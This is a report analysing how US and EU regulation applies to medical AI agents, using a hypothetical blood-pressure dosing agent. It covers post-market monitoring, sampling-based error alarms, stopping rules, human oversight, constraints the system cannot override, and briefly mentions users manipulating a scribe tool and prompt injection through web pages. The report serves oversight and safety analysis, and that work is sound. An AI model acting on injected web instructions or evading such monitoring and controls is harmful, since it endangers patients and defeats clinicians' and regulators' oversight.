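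Compensation for injuries falls under separate rules. From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product. If a defective component makes a device defective, and the device maker integrated it with the supplier's consent, an injured patient can claim against either company. The supplier of the blood-pressure agent's model could therefore have to pay for an injury, even though the blood-pressure company remains the only manufacturer under device law.

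## How far can monitoring after release replace proof before it?

Most of the official system for monitoring medical devices after release depends on somebody connecting an injury to the product, and a patient can't claim compensation until somebody does. When an infusion pump stops, a nurse notices and reports it, but perhaps nobody will notice when an agent gives plausible but wrong advice.

### Complaints, incident reports and corrections

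In RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, the Medical Device Manufacturers Association (MDMA), a US trade group, says the quality rules already require makers to monitor feedback, handle complaints, control products that don't meet requirements, and make improvements.

US makers generally have 30 days to tell FDA after learning that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that would be likely to do so if it happened again. A maker that corrects or removes a product to reduce a health risk must usually report the action within ten working days.

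Hospitals must also report device-related deaths and serious injuries, but doctors' offices and patients don't have to. Many of the clinics that use the blood-pressure agent would count as doctors' offices, so its maker might hear of a bad outcome only if somebody decided to complain.

Suppose the agent relies on the fourteen-month-old potassium result and the patient's dose goes up. Three weeks later the patient arrives at a hospital with weakness and an irregular heartbeat. The doctors find high potassium, a known side effect of lisinopril, and stop the drug. They would probably record a drug reaction, since they see no sign that an agent proposed the dose.

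Even if the clinic traces the error, the company may not know how to classify it. FDA's regulation defines a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. The software ran without a fault and the potassium result was real, so whether the agent malfunctioned depends on whether its specification required a recent result. But a general-purpose agent has no specification for most of what it might be asked to do.

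The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) criticizes FDA's reporting tool for having categories for malfunctions, injuries and deaths but none for AI-specific risks. It suggests recording how stable the algorithm is and whether the patients differ from those in the training data. That would make reports more useful, but it wouldn't help anyone notice an error.

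Existing reports often contain too little information to tell whether the AI was involved. In 2024 Jessica Handley and colleagues published a review of 429 reports to FDA about AI-enabled devices. They judged 108 potentially related to the AI and could not classify another 148 for lack of information.

Gradual decline is harder still to report, because no single event marks it. The *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), from the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates devices, describes this problem. Current surveillance requirements assume that changes in performance are discrete and detectable, and an incident usually triggers regulatory action. If an agent asks fewer and fewer patients about missed doses, each conversation may still look acceptable on its own.

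Agents have one advantage over most older devices because their makers can log every step. Once the blood-pressure company knows about the potassium error, it can search all past sessions for dose proposals based on old results and contact the affected patients' clinics. It can also run the same check on every new session. But it can check only for errors it has thought of.

### Would new monitoring rules duplicate old ones?

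On 30 September 2025, the FDA asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) lists performance metrics, monitoring tools, data sources and triggers for reassessment among the topics. MedTech Dive reported that the agency received more than 100 comments.

AdvaMed, the largest US trade association for device makers, told FDA that the quality rules already provide "robust mechanisms" for surveillance. It warned that duplicative or prescriptive requirements could harm safety and innovation. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association (MDMA) also opposed universal monitoring and argued that a locked AI model, one that doesn't change by itself, may not need any.

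AdvaMed's concern about duplication is reasonable, because a second complaints system for AI would cost money and find few problems that the first one missed. But the existing rules let each maker decide how hard to look for errors that nobody complains about. MDMA's argument doesn't suit agents, because the blood-pressure agent could run on a locked model and still get worse if a website changed or a clinic renamed its laboratory tests.

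The American Hospital Association wants to shift more of the monitoring from hospitals to vendors. Rural hospitals in particular may lack the staff to check AI tools. The association asked for standards that set performance metrics, thresholds for further evaluation and rules on what vendors tell users. It also warned that a separate framework for evaluation after release could be redundant, and it wanted clinical decision support exempted. Under that exemption, a version of the blood-pressure agent that qualifies for the American exclusion would go unmonitored, although it could give the same kinds of wrong advice as a version that doesn't qualify.

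Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive in 2026 that monitoring standards "are still looser than they should be". She considers vendors responsible for keeping their products working well, but said that in her experience they don't always do so. Patients who answered the 2025 request wanted monitoring to cover more than injuries. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, mentioned extra visits, extra tests and confusion about why a care plan had changed. Incident reports would rarely capture these problems, but a short survey of the agent's users could.

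### Retesting, sampling and drift detection

FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, which Wilson Sonsini summarise, describes more active ways to look for errors. Under *periodic benchmarking*, the maker would repeat its pre-release tests on a schedule and after events such as a change to the underlying model. This is well suited to detecting changes a supplier makes to a model without warning, because the test cases stay the same and any change in the score must come from the product or its sources. But fixed test cases can't detect a change in the patients. If a clinic starts enrolling people with advanced kidney disease, the score will stay the same even if the product makes more errors for them.

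In *sample-based clinician review*, qualified, independent clinicians would judge a sample of the agent's inputs and outputs from real cases against criteria set in advance. This can reveal mistakes that the test writers did not anticipate, but it takes a lot of expert time.

*Performance degradation monitoring*, or drift detection, looks for shifts in the patients, the data or the model's components. Much of this is counting, which a computer can do for every session. Suppose the blood-pressure agent normally proposes a higher dose in 20% of its 8,000 sessions a month. Chance alone would move that figure by about half a percentage point, so a rise to 22% would stand out. But the rise wouldn't show that anything was wrong, because blood pressure tends to go up in cold weather and the agent might be responding correctly.

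MHRA found the same difficulty in setting alarms for several products. One pathology program's sensitivity was about 91% but varied noticeably from week to week, which its maker attributed to changes in the patients. MHRA concluded that makers should justify their thresholds both statistically and clinically, because a statistically detectable change may not matter clinically.

FDA has also asked whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring, and how to evaluate them. A language model could read all 8,000 sessions, but the graders that Abou Mrad and colleagues reviewed were poor at spotting omissions. MHRA's work on a National Health Service tool that summarises hospital stays also confirmed that a model's judgement was not enough as the only safeguard. A model could reasonably pick out suspicious sessions for clinicians to review, provided they also checked a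 random sample of the sessions it had passed.

### What 200 reviews a month can detect

Suppose 1% of the agent's outputs contain a serious error, and a fault at the model supplier doubles this to 2%. Clinicians review 200 randomly chosen outputs a month. On average, they would find two serious errors a month before the fault and four after it, but the monthly counts would vary by chance. If the company sets an alarm at five or more errors in a month, the alarm will sound in about 37% of months after the fault and about 5% of months before it.

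The company would wait 2.7 months for the alarm on average, with about a one-in-four chance of no alarm in the first three months. If the agent produces 8,000 outputs a month, the fault adds 80 serious errors each month, or more than 200 before the average alarm. Lowering the threshold to four errors would catch the doubling in 57% of months but raise the false alarm rate to 14%. Reviewing more outputs would improve detection without increasing false alarms.

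| Outputs reviewed each month | Errors that trigger the alarm | Chance of catching the doubling that month | Chance of a false alarm that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5 | 37% | 5% |
| 500 | 10 | 54% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 16 | 85% | 5% |
| 1,300 | 20 | 90% | 4% |

At three minutes per output, 200 reviews take ten hours and 1,300 take 65 hours. A large company could handle that workload, but a small one might have to pool several months of results, which would delay the alarm again.

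These figures assume that reviewers spot every serious error in their sample. If they spot half, they see the error rate double from 0.5% to 1%, and an alarm set at five errors in 200 reviews catches that rise in only about 5% of months. Sampling can also miss problems in small groups of patients. If one patient in twenty has kidney disease, a sample of 200 includes about ten such patients, far too few to reveal a problem that affects only them. The company should therefore review more of the cases where an error would do most harm, and set a separate alarm for them.

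The sample also has to include patients for whom the agent did nothing, because an overlooked reading leaves no draft or message to review.

Clinicians' checking also needs monitoring. MHRA reports that users may examine outputs less closely as a product proves reliable, and that workshop participants suggested tracking how long people spend on a review and how much they edit. If clinicians once took two minutes to review and sign a draft and now take eight seconds, their review probably offers less protection than it did when FDA authorised the agent.

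### Should FDA accept less proof in return?

In a paper quoted by Innolitics, FDA says it is considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative device's benefits and risks by relying more on monitoring after release. Innolitics, whose clients would benefit, considers this the most important sentence in the paper. It argues that a study done months before launch covers one version and one group of patients, and can bankrupt a company that has no revenue yet. Monitoring continues for as long as the product is on sale and can find failures that nobody predicted.

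The session counts partly support this argument. Ruling out a serious error rate above about 1 in 1,000 took 3,000 test encounters without a serious error. At 8,000 sessions a month, the blood-pressure agent would pass that number in less than two weeks, with real patients and real laboratory names. But clinicians would still have to check the sessions, and checking 3,000 at three minutes each would take 150 hours. Replacing testing before release with monitoring after it therefore saves less work than the number of sessions suggests.

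Monitoring also finds an error only after a patient has received the advice, whereas an error in a simulated case harms nobody. This may be acceptable when mistakes show up quickly and can be reversed, as with a dose that makes someone dizzy. It is much harder to defend when the agent is answering a message about chest pain. Some harms also appear too slowly for monitoring to help. If the agent undertreats high blood pressure, the resulting strokes may come years later, among many that would have happened anyway.

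Lenz notes on the FDA Law Blog that FDA's guidance on weighing benefits and risks already allows monitoring to replace some proof before release. A product going through premarket approval or De Novo may be authorised while questions about its effectiveness remain, if data will be collected after release. But in Lenz's experience, the agency's device centre has been "reluctant to adopt this trade-off". Lenz adds that FDA may need new legal powers for its ideas about monitoring. A company that invested in monitoring in the hope of a smaller study would therefore be relying on a change in FDA's habits and possibly in the law.

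For the blood-pressure agent, it would be fairest to let monitoring replace proof of benefit more than proof of safety. The company could start selling the agent with limited evidence of how much it lowers patients' blood pressure, then measure the effect in use. Before release, it would still have to show that the agent recognises emergencies, checks potassium and stops when a tool fails. Testers can write thousands of test cases for these behaviours cheaply, so there is little reason to wait for failures to occur with patients.

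### TEMPO

Limbic's therapy agent is already reaching patients on terms like these through TEMPO, a pilot that FDA runs alongside a Medicare payment model called ACCESS. ACCESS pays health care organisations regularly to manage patients' chronic conditions. FDA (2026) reports that its first cohort began in July.

Under TEMPO, FDA may agree not to enforce certain requirements against a participating manufacturer, including premarket authorisation and the rules for investigational devices, according to its *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*. The manufacturer collects data on patient outcomes, and FDA expects it to apply for authorisation eventually. This enforcement discretion covers only use within ACCESS. Organisations that use a TEMPO device must obtain enhanced consent from patients, according to Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2*.

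FDA expects to choose up to about ten US makers in each of four clinical areas, or 40 in all. The areas are early heart, kidney and metabolic disease; established forms of the same diseases; chronic musculoskeletal pain; and depression or anxiety. A device must support clinician-supervised outpatient treatment and must not present a potential for serious risk. Four companies had joined by 21 August, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*. They include SonderMind, which is creating an app for adults with moderate depression or anxiety.

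FDA selected Dexcom first for the TEMPO pilot, on 22 July. Dexcom's wellness feature needed no FDA submission, but its TEMPO product goes further, offering tailored guidance and helping to screen for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes. FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether selected devices are effective for these uses. FDA gives six months as an example interval for makers to report new risks and adverse events. On that schedule, Dexcom's first report would be due around January 2027, so it is too early to judge the pilot by its results.

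The blood-pressure agent treats one of the listed conditions, and its drafting version might qualify if the company excluded patients with kidney disease. The version that sends orders to the pharmacy would have more trouble meeting the requirement on serious risk. TEMPO will therefore produce the most evidence about products whose mistakes are mild, for which it was already easiest to accept monitoring after release in place of proof before it.

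Monitoring data may also be hard to interpret. FDA suggests that applicants submit performance goals and a statistical plan, but its list doesn't include a comparison group. People often join a blood-pressure programme when their readings are unusually high, and those readings tend to fall somewhat even without treatment. This could account for some or all of an average drop of five points.

TEMPO still produces more information than enforcement discretion usually does. FDA's January 2026 policy on software that gives a single recommendation, for example, doesn't limit the number of makers or patients and doesn't require anyone to report outcomes. State pilots that let AI prescribe have a different legal basis, the states' power over medical practice.

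### The UK's AI Airlock

A regulatory sandbox lets companies and a regulator test the rules on real products in a controlled setting. The second phase of the MHRA's sandbox, the AI Airlock, ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and accepted seven products from 51 applications. Four of the seven took part only in simulation exercises. The phase produced case studies and recommendations, so it was mainly a way for the regulator to learn.

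The most useful result came from TORTUS, a product that listens to consultations and writes the notes. Its maker tested two safeguards, first in a virtual environment and then in a shadow run alongside real use. One safeguard removed invented content and worked in both tests. The other was meant to stop users from manipulating the product into exceeding its purpose. It worked well in the virtual environment but had no significant effect in the shadow run, because real users weren't trying to manipulate the product.

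Even so, the MHRA reports possible out-of-scope content in about 39% of real notes without active guardrails and 20% with them. The product could drift from recording a consultation towards giving clinical advice without any attack. The second safeguard would have kept passing the virtual tests if they had been repeated every month, which is a strong reason to sample real outputs as well.

The maker of the hospital-summary tool tried linking updates to monitoring. It tracked measures such as invented content and completeness, and a planned change could go ahead only if those measures met their thresholds. A company with a predetermined change control plan could do the same, so that an agent already performing badly wouldn't receive further changes until somebody had found the cause.

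An outside evaluator, Woodnewton, found that participants were very satisfied with the Airlock but wanted clearer guidance from it. Technical experts thought testing needed six to twelve months, but the whole engagement period lasted six. The government has since funded a third phase at £1.2 million a year until 2029, according to Pharmafile's *MHRA expands its pioneering AI Airlock programme with £3.6m funding boost* (2026). Participants suggested that it cover agentic AI. Based on MHRA's descriptions, none of the seven products in the second phase orders treatment.

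### Who would stop a failing agent?

An alarm protects patients only if somebody acts on it. The blood-pressure company could act fastest, because it runs the agent on its own servers and can switch off a function for every clinic within minutes. But it loses money when it switches a function off, and it decides which outputs count as serious errors. A clinic can stop using the agent, but it sees only its own patients and may have too few to recognise a pattern.

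The FDA has asked how to divide monitoring duties among makers, clinicians, hospitals, professional societies and others, according to Arnold & Porter. Several of these groups could help find problems, but if they all share responsibility for acting, each may wait for another to go first.

FDA can order a maker to stop distributing a device and to tell health professionals to stop using it, but only if the agency finds a reasonable probability that the device would cause serious harm to health or death. It can also ask a court for an injunction. These powers work better against a clear defect, such as a cracked valve in a pump, than against an agent whose serious error rate has risen from 1% to 2%. The company could reply that most of those errors harm nobody and that patients would do worse without the agent. To answer, FDA would need data that the company holds. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer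 at Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that FDA may end up "heavily relying on the companies themselves to provide updates".

A stopping rule agreed in advance would avoid much of this argument. For example, if 1,300 reviews found 20 serious errors, the rule could require the company to do another 1,300 within a week, and to suspend dose proposals if the second result was also bad. The second round matters because a 4% false alarm rate means roughly one false alarm every two years, and a needless shutdown would leave patients without a service they rely on. The agent could keep collecting readings and alerting the clinic while the company investigated.

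FDA can make such a rule binding by attaching conditions to a premarket approval or by writing special controls for a new device type that comes through De Novo. A product that comes through a 510(k) is usually subject to the controls of an existing category, and UpDoc's category had no controls about language models. FDA can separately order surveillance of some class II and III devices, including those whose failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. It can generally require this for no more than three years unless the maker agrees to longer, but an agent may need monitoring for as long as its model and sources can change.

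FDA has more leverage over a TEMPO participant than over a company whose device it has already authorised. Premarket requirements still legally apply to the participant's product, so if FDA ended its enforcement discretion, the company would need authorisation to continue. Once FDA has authorised a device, it has to justify removing it. If FDA accepts less proof before release, it should therefore set the stopping rule, and decide who checks the data behind it, before it grants authorisation.

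## Do the European rules fit agents any better?

In Europe, devices are certified by notified bodies rather than authorised by an agency, so no agency could write a stopping rule into an agent's authorisation. How closely a notified body examines a device depends on the device's class, which for software usually comes from Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation.

### From Rule 11 to a certificate

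Rule 11 puts software in at least class IIa if it provides information that people use to decide on diagnosis or treatment. It moves up to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Read literally, the rule would put most dosing software in class III, since a wrong dose can kill. Under the more workable reading in the Medical Device Coordination Group's software guidance (MDCG 2019-11), the class depends on both how serious the patient's situation is and how much the output contributes to care.

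| Patient's situation | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives clinical management | Output only informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Not serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

High blood pressure that needs drugs is probably a serious situation but not a critical one. The version of the blood-pressure agent that drafts doses for a clinician drives clinical management, so it would be class IIa. The version that sends orders to the pharmacy treats the patient, so it would be class IIb. But a device takes the highest class that any part of its intended purpose requires. If the company's stated purpose includes telling patients how urgently they need help, both versions would be at least class IIb, because chest pain is a critical situation. If the company claimed that the agent gives "medical advice to adults", the agent would probably be class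 III.

FDA's grid uses similar factors but doesn't assign a class, so the company can learn more from the European table about the review it faces. Rule 11 itself, though, is written for software that gives information to a person, who then decides. The pharmacy version makes the decision, and only the guidance, which isn't binding, addresses that difference.

All three classes need a notified body, which audits the company's quality system and reviews its technical documentation. For classes IIa and IIb, it may review only a sample of the company's devices, but this doesn't help a company with one product. The notified body audits the company again at least once a year. It can ask for more tests, but Europe has no common test for agents, so two notified bodies could ask the same company for quite different evidence.

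The maker must also carry out a *clinical evaluation*, which for software has to show that the output is validly associated with the patient's condition, that the software produces it accurately and reliably, and that it is clinically useful for the intended patients. Showing the association takes a few pages for a program that detects collapsed lungs. The blood-pressure company could show the association for lisinopril doses by citing published trials. But the company would have to make a separate case for each other kind of advice the agent gives, and it cannot list them all if the agent accepts any request.

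Annex I of the regulation also requires makers to design software to ensure "repeatability, reliability and performance" in line with its intended use, which may be hard for agents to meet. An agent that proposes 20 milligrams on one run and a second drug on the next isn't repeatable in the ordinary sense, even if both proposals are acceptable. The company could argue that the agent repeatably stays within a range of acceptable treatments. A notified body might well accept that argument, but it would first have to agree on the range.

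### Why the agent is also a high-risk AI system

Article 6(1) of the EU AI Act makes a medical AI system high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and if the device needs a notified body's assessment. The blood-pressure agent meets both conditions. MDCG (2025) and the AI Board, through which member states coordinate their work on the Act, jointly wrote 36 non-binding answers on how the Act fits together with the medical device rules.

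A product's device class affects whether the AI Act treats it as high-risk, but being high-risk under the Act doesn't raise its device class. Products in the lowest class, which usually need no notified body, don't face the Act's high-risk duties, and neither does software that a hospital builds for its own use. A hospital that connected a rented model to its own records could therefore run a dosing agent without a notified body's review or those duties. It would still have to meet the device regulation's conditions for in-house products, including justifying that no equivalent product on the market would serve its patients adequately. MDCG acknowledges that in-house AI can carry risks and promises further guidance.

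For high-risk devices, the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements during its ordinary device assessment, so the company doesn't need a second certificate.

None of the 36 answers discusses agents built on language models. The closest example is a highly autonomous surgical robot. No EU body appears to have published a counterpart to FDA's August paper. However, the Act's definition of an AI system easily covers agents. It includes systems with varying levels of autonomy whose outputs can influence "physical or virtual environments", and an order sent to a pharmacy is such an output.

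### What the AI Act adds for an agent

The Act's most useful requirement for agents is human oversight. Under Article 14, makers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The oversight measures must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context.

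Article 14 doesn't require a clinician to approve each order beforehand, so the pharmacy version isn't automatically unlawful. But MDCG interprets the article as calling for built-in constraints that the system can't override. A maximum dose would therefore belong in the code that connects the agent to the pharmacy, not in the agent's instructions.

The surgical example shows that a stop button can also be dangerous. A robot's design shouldn't let a person intervene at a critical point if that would leave the patient at risk. The blood-pressure agent could create the same problem over several days. Suppose it is switching a patient with a cough from lisinopril to another drug, and a clinician stops it after it has cancelled the first prescription but before it has ordered the second. The patient would have no treatment. The stop function therefore needs to finish or undo whatever the agent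 has begun, or hand it to a named person.

The Act also gives duties to the clinic as the *deployer*, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. The clinic has to assign competent people to oversee the agent, monitor its operation, and tell the maker about risks. By contrast, the Medical Device Regulation gives users no regulatory responsibilities, according to *EU AI Act and MDR regulate AI-enabled devices*, a commentary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The Act's duties could help with the agent's less obvious errors, since a clinic can see what happens to its patients and the maker often can't. But a patient who uses an agent privately at home isn't a deployer, and if the company sold directly to patients, no clinic would share the work of oversight.

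Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. An X-ray program's log can be short, because each result comes from one image. An agent's log is useful only if it includes each tool call and its result. A log of finished drafts would show that the agent proposed 20 milligrams, but not that it relied on a fourteen-month-old potassium result or which web page it opened. The Act doesn't specify this level of detail for medical systems. It requires makers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, but that minimum is too short for investigating harms such as strokes after years of undertreatment.

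The Act also requires makers to monitor, where relevant, how their system interacts with other AI systems. MDCG calls this the major change to monitoring after release. For example, an AI scribe might wrongly write in a patient's notes that she stopped lisinopril because of a cough. The blood-pressure agent would read the note and propose another drug, even though each product might have passed when tested alone. Such combinations will become more common as clinics adopt more AI products, and incident reports about a single device are a poor way to find them.

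Two further provisions suit agents better than they suit older software. Makers must test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance, so the law allows for systems that are right only some of the time. They must also protect these systems against AI-specific attacks, including inputs designed to make a model fail. This requirement covers prompt injection through web pages, although the Act doesn't mention web browsing.

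### Duties that mostly add documents

Other parts of the Act add less. It requires technical documentation, risk management throughout the product's life, and a quality management system that covers at least thirteen aspects. Device makers already have versions of all three. MDCG strongly encourages them to add the new material to their existing files, and the Act allows a single set of technical documentation. The new material includes risks to fundamental rights, which device files rarely discuss. But most of it would describe the same agent in more detail, still starting from its intended purpose.

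The Act's data governance rules are harder to apply. They require training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. A company that trains an X-ray program can examine its images and find, for example, that few came from older women. The blood-pressure company can examine its test cases in the same way, but it can't inspect the data used to train a rented model. For systems developed without training a model, the Act applies these requirements only to the test data. It isn't clear whether a company can use that exception when somebody else trained the model. If it can't, its documentation will consist largely of whatever the model supplier chooses to disclose.

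The guidance is more lenient on planned changes. According to MDCG, a change that the AI Act exempts because the maker determined it in advance shouldn't count as a change to the certified device under the Medical Device Regulation either, so the company would avoid a second review. However, this applies to systems that continue to learn after release. The guidance doesn't discuss models that stay frozen until the supplier replaces them, as the blood-pressure agent's may. MDCG expects future EU guidance to be based on IMDRF's work on change control plans.

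### The Digital Omnibus

None of the AI Act's high-risk duties applies to medical devices yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 regulation that amends the Act, moved the date to 2 August 2028, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports. The law firm Taylor Wessing attributes the delay to missing technical standards, guidance and assessment bodies.

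Products already on sale get a grace period. If a maker has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the deadline, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting the high-risk duties. The exemption ends with the first significant design change after that date. An X-ray program could stay on sale unchanged for years. The blood-pressure company, whose supplier may retire an AI model after about a year, would probably lose the exemption the next time it replaces the model. The products that change most therefore lose the exemption soonest, which seems right for safety, even if nobody designed the grace period with agents in mind.

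The Omnibus also narrows what counts as a safety component. AI features that only assist users or optimise performance will no longer make a product high-risk if their failure wouldn't endanger anyone, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). This may exempt a scheduling assistant inside an infusion pump, but it does not exempt the blood-pressure agent, which is itself the device.

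The Omnibus divides supervision of general assistants in an odd way. The Commission's AI Office gains exclusive responsibility for AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, but not for systems related to products such as medical devices. If a large model developer sold a health assistant, the AI Office would supervise it unless it had a medical purpose that made it a device. National authorities would then supervise it instead, even though the AI Office knows more about general-purpose models.

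### Why machinery left and devices stayed

An annex to the AI Act divides regulated products into Sections A and B. Products in Section A, including medical devices, must meet the Act's high-risk duties directly. Only a few articles of the Act apply to products in Section B, and the law for each sector has to supply the AI requirements. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, but the Commission must still write the Act's substantive requirements into machinery law by 2 August 2028.

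Parliament wanted the same for devices. On 26 March 2026 it backed moving them to Section B by a large majority, according to Medical Device Network. The Council, which represents member states' governments, wanted to keep them under both laws. Talks failed on 28 April, according to MedTech Europe (2026), the industry's European trade association, and the negotiators reached a deal on the night of 6 to 7 May. Parliament adopted the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July.

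The different treatment seems to result more from bargaining than from any technical difference between machines and devices. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) attributes the industrial exemption to sustained pressure from Germany and says the Council's position prevailed for devices. MedTech Europe lobbied for the losing side, but its account fits the published positions. The negotiators could also postpone the question of devices more easily because the Commission had already proposed a separate reform of device law.

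As a compromise, the Commission can limit particular AI Act requirements where device law already provides equivalent protection. From August 2028, makers will have to satisfy both laws until the Commission uses that power.

### The Commission's reform of device law

The separate reform is the European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (COM(2025) 1023), published on 16 December 2025. Its stated aim is to reduce the burden of the device rules, and one amendment would rewrite Rule 11.

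Lawyers disagree about the effect of the new wording. Baker McKenzie (2025) expect some software to move into lower classes, where it would no longer need a notified body. Bristows think the change only confirms that class I medical software barely exists, and Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* takes the same view. Gleiss Lutz's *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR* explains how both readings are possible. The proposal makes class I the general rule for medical software, but its list of situations that require a higher class is so broad that software could land in class IIa merely because people use it in "non-serious situations". A Commission official quoted by RAPS said the aim was to match software classes to clinical risk and avoid placing products too high.

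The blood-pressure agent would probably need review by a notified body on either reading, since a wrong dose can do serious harm. The dispute matters more for products that can do less harm, such as an agent that coaches people with occasional back pain. If that agent dropped to class I, it would no longer need that review. Under Article 6(1), it would also lose its high-risk status and the logging and oversight duties that come with it.

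Several other amendments, which Gleiss Lutz describe, would apply once a product is on sale.

| | Current rule | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | Valid for up to five years | No fixed end, with periodic reviews that depend on risk |
| Safety update report, classes IIb and III | Every year | Every two years |
| Safety update report, class IIa | Every two years | When necessary |
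| Reporting the less severe kinds of serious incident | Within 15 days | Within 30 days |
| Hospital-built devices | For the hospital's own use | Transfer to other institutions allowed in the interest of public health |

Ending fixed five-year certificates would matter little for agents. The blood-pressure agent might run on five different models in that time, so renewal was never much of a check. Periodic reviews could be a better check if notified bodies timed them to follow major changes. Less frequent safety reports are harder to defend. At 8,000 sessions a month, a class IIb agent would handle about 192,000 sessions between reports, twice as many as now. The company would still have to monitor the agent, but the notified body would see the collected results less often. The hospital amendment would also let an agent spread beyond the hospital that built it without review by a notified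 body.

Some of the changes would help a small company. Notified bodies would have to cut their standard fees by at least half for the smallest firms. Makers could more easily use computer simulation as evidence, and in some cases could prove safety and performance without clinical data. The proposal would also require makers to report security weaknesses that attackers are actively exploiting. This duty could cover a web page that misdirects the agent through hidden instructions.

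Trevino, in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, lists "streamlined change control" among the proposal's general benefits. Streamlining would help agents most if it let the maker and the notified body agree on a list of future changes in advance. Such an agreement will matter even more if devices leave Section A, because the AI Act's provision on predetermined changes would no longer apply to them directly.

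### One set of rules or two?

The Commission's proposal would move medical devices to Section B, a change the Omnibus negotiators rejected. A new Article 5(8) in the Medical Device Regulation would require the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules for devices. Osborne Clarke's *EU MDR and IVDR poised to remain main framework for medical AI* (2026) points out that the proposal doesn't prescribe those rules, so their content would depend on later Commission acts. Notified bodies that assess high-risk AI would still have to meet some of the AI Act's requirements for assessors.

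MedTech Europe wants a single route to compliance under device law. It argues that the device regulations are already rigorous, and that a second layer of rules adds complexity and may delay patients' access to new products without raising the standard. The objection is fair for quality systems and technical files, where the second law mostly adds documentation. It is weaker for logging, monitoring of interactions between AI products, and constraints that a system can't override, because device law has general requirements on safety and risk but doesn't specify these measures. According to Trevino, even MedTech Europe finds that the Commission's draft doesn't yet provide the necessary legal clarity.

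The TÜV association (TÜV-Verband), whose members include companies that work as notified bodies, takes the other side. In September it warned against using the device reform as cover for a "sector exit" from the AI Act (*EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, 2026). Its members would earn less from a system with fewer assessments, just as MedTech Europe's would spend less. The association has proposed lighter and cheaper reviews for makers with a proven record of quality, instead of cutting checks across the board. A young company with its first agent would have no such record, so it would get the full review, which seems appropriate.

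The strongest reason for caution is that device law doesn't regulate users such as clinics. The Commission could fairly easily copy the maker's duties on logs and oversight into device rules, but it might find it harder to copy the clinic's duties to supervise the agent and report problems. Hogan Lovells expect human oversight to remain a core principle whatever happens, and advise makers to design for Article 14 now. Even if makers build the oversight controls, device law alone would not require clinics to use them.

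Neither Parliament nor the Council has finished its work on the proposal. On 1 July 2026, the rapporteur of Parliament's public health committee published a draft report with more than 130 amendments. In early December the committee approved a text that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December.

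The Council adopted its own position on 8 December. In *Medizinprodukte*, published the same day, TÜV-Verband welcomed some progress but warned of safety gaps from fewer independent checks and weaker AI requirements. That suggests the governments now accept at least part of what they blocked in May. They didn't go as far on certificates as industry wanted, since Pharma Deutschland complains in *MDR-Reform* that a duty to recertify remains. Until Parliament and the Council agree on a common text, the blood-pressure company has to prepare for both laws from 2 August 2028.

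## Should agents be licensed like clinicians?

Device law in the United States and the European Union is written for products with a stated purpose. Some doctors, lawyers and economists argue that an agent that questions patients and adjusts their drugs is more like a clinician than a pump, and that governments should license it as they license clinicians.

States license doctors without testing them on every case they will see. Medical students pass national exams, then treat patients for years while senior doctors check their work. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants may perform some tasks but not others. All of them have to keep their knowledge current, and a state board can suspend anyone who turns out to be dangerous. These checks let patients trust strangers with open-ended work, though they don't prove that a particular doctor is safe.

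American states began licensing doctors in the late nineteenth century, when the market was full of unevenly trained practitioners and dubious remedies. Bressman (2026) writes in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* that training became uniform only after the Flexner Report of 1910 exposed how much medical schools varied. Bressman, who teaches medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks medical AI is at a similar stage, with companies choosing their own benchmarks and promising to study performance after launch.

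### What the proposals would require

Bressman and three co-authors published a detailed licensing scheme in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in November 2025. Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, has summarised it. A model would pass national tests of defined competencies and then serve a "residency", a supervised pilot in health systems with AI expertise. Its licence would list the permitted functions, the patients, the degree of autonomy and the supervision each function needs. Each hospital could set tighter limits, much as it decides which operations a surgeon may perform there. The FDA could still assess products before sale, so that developers wouldn't have to apply to 50 states.

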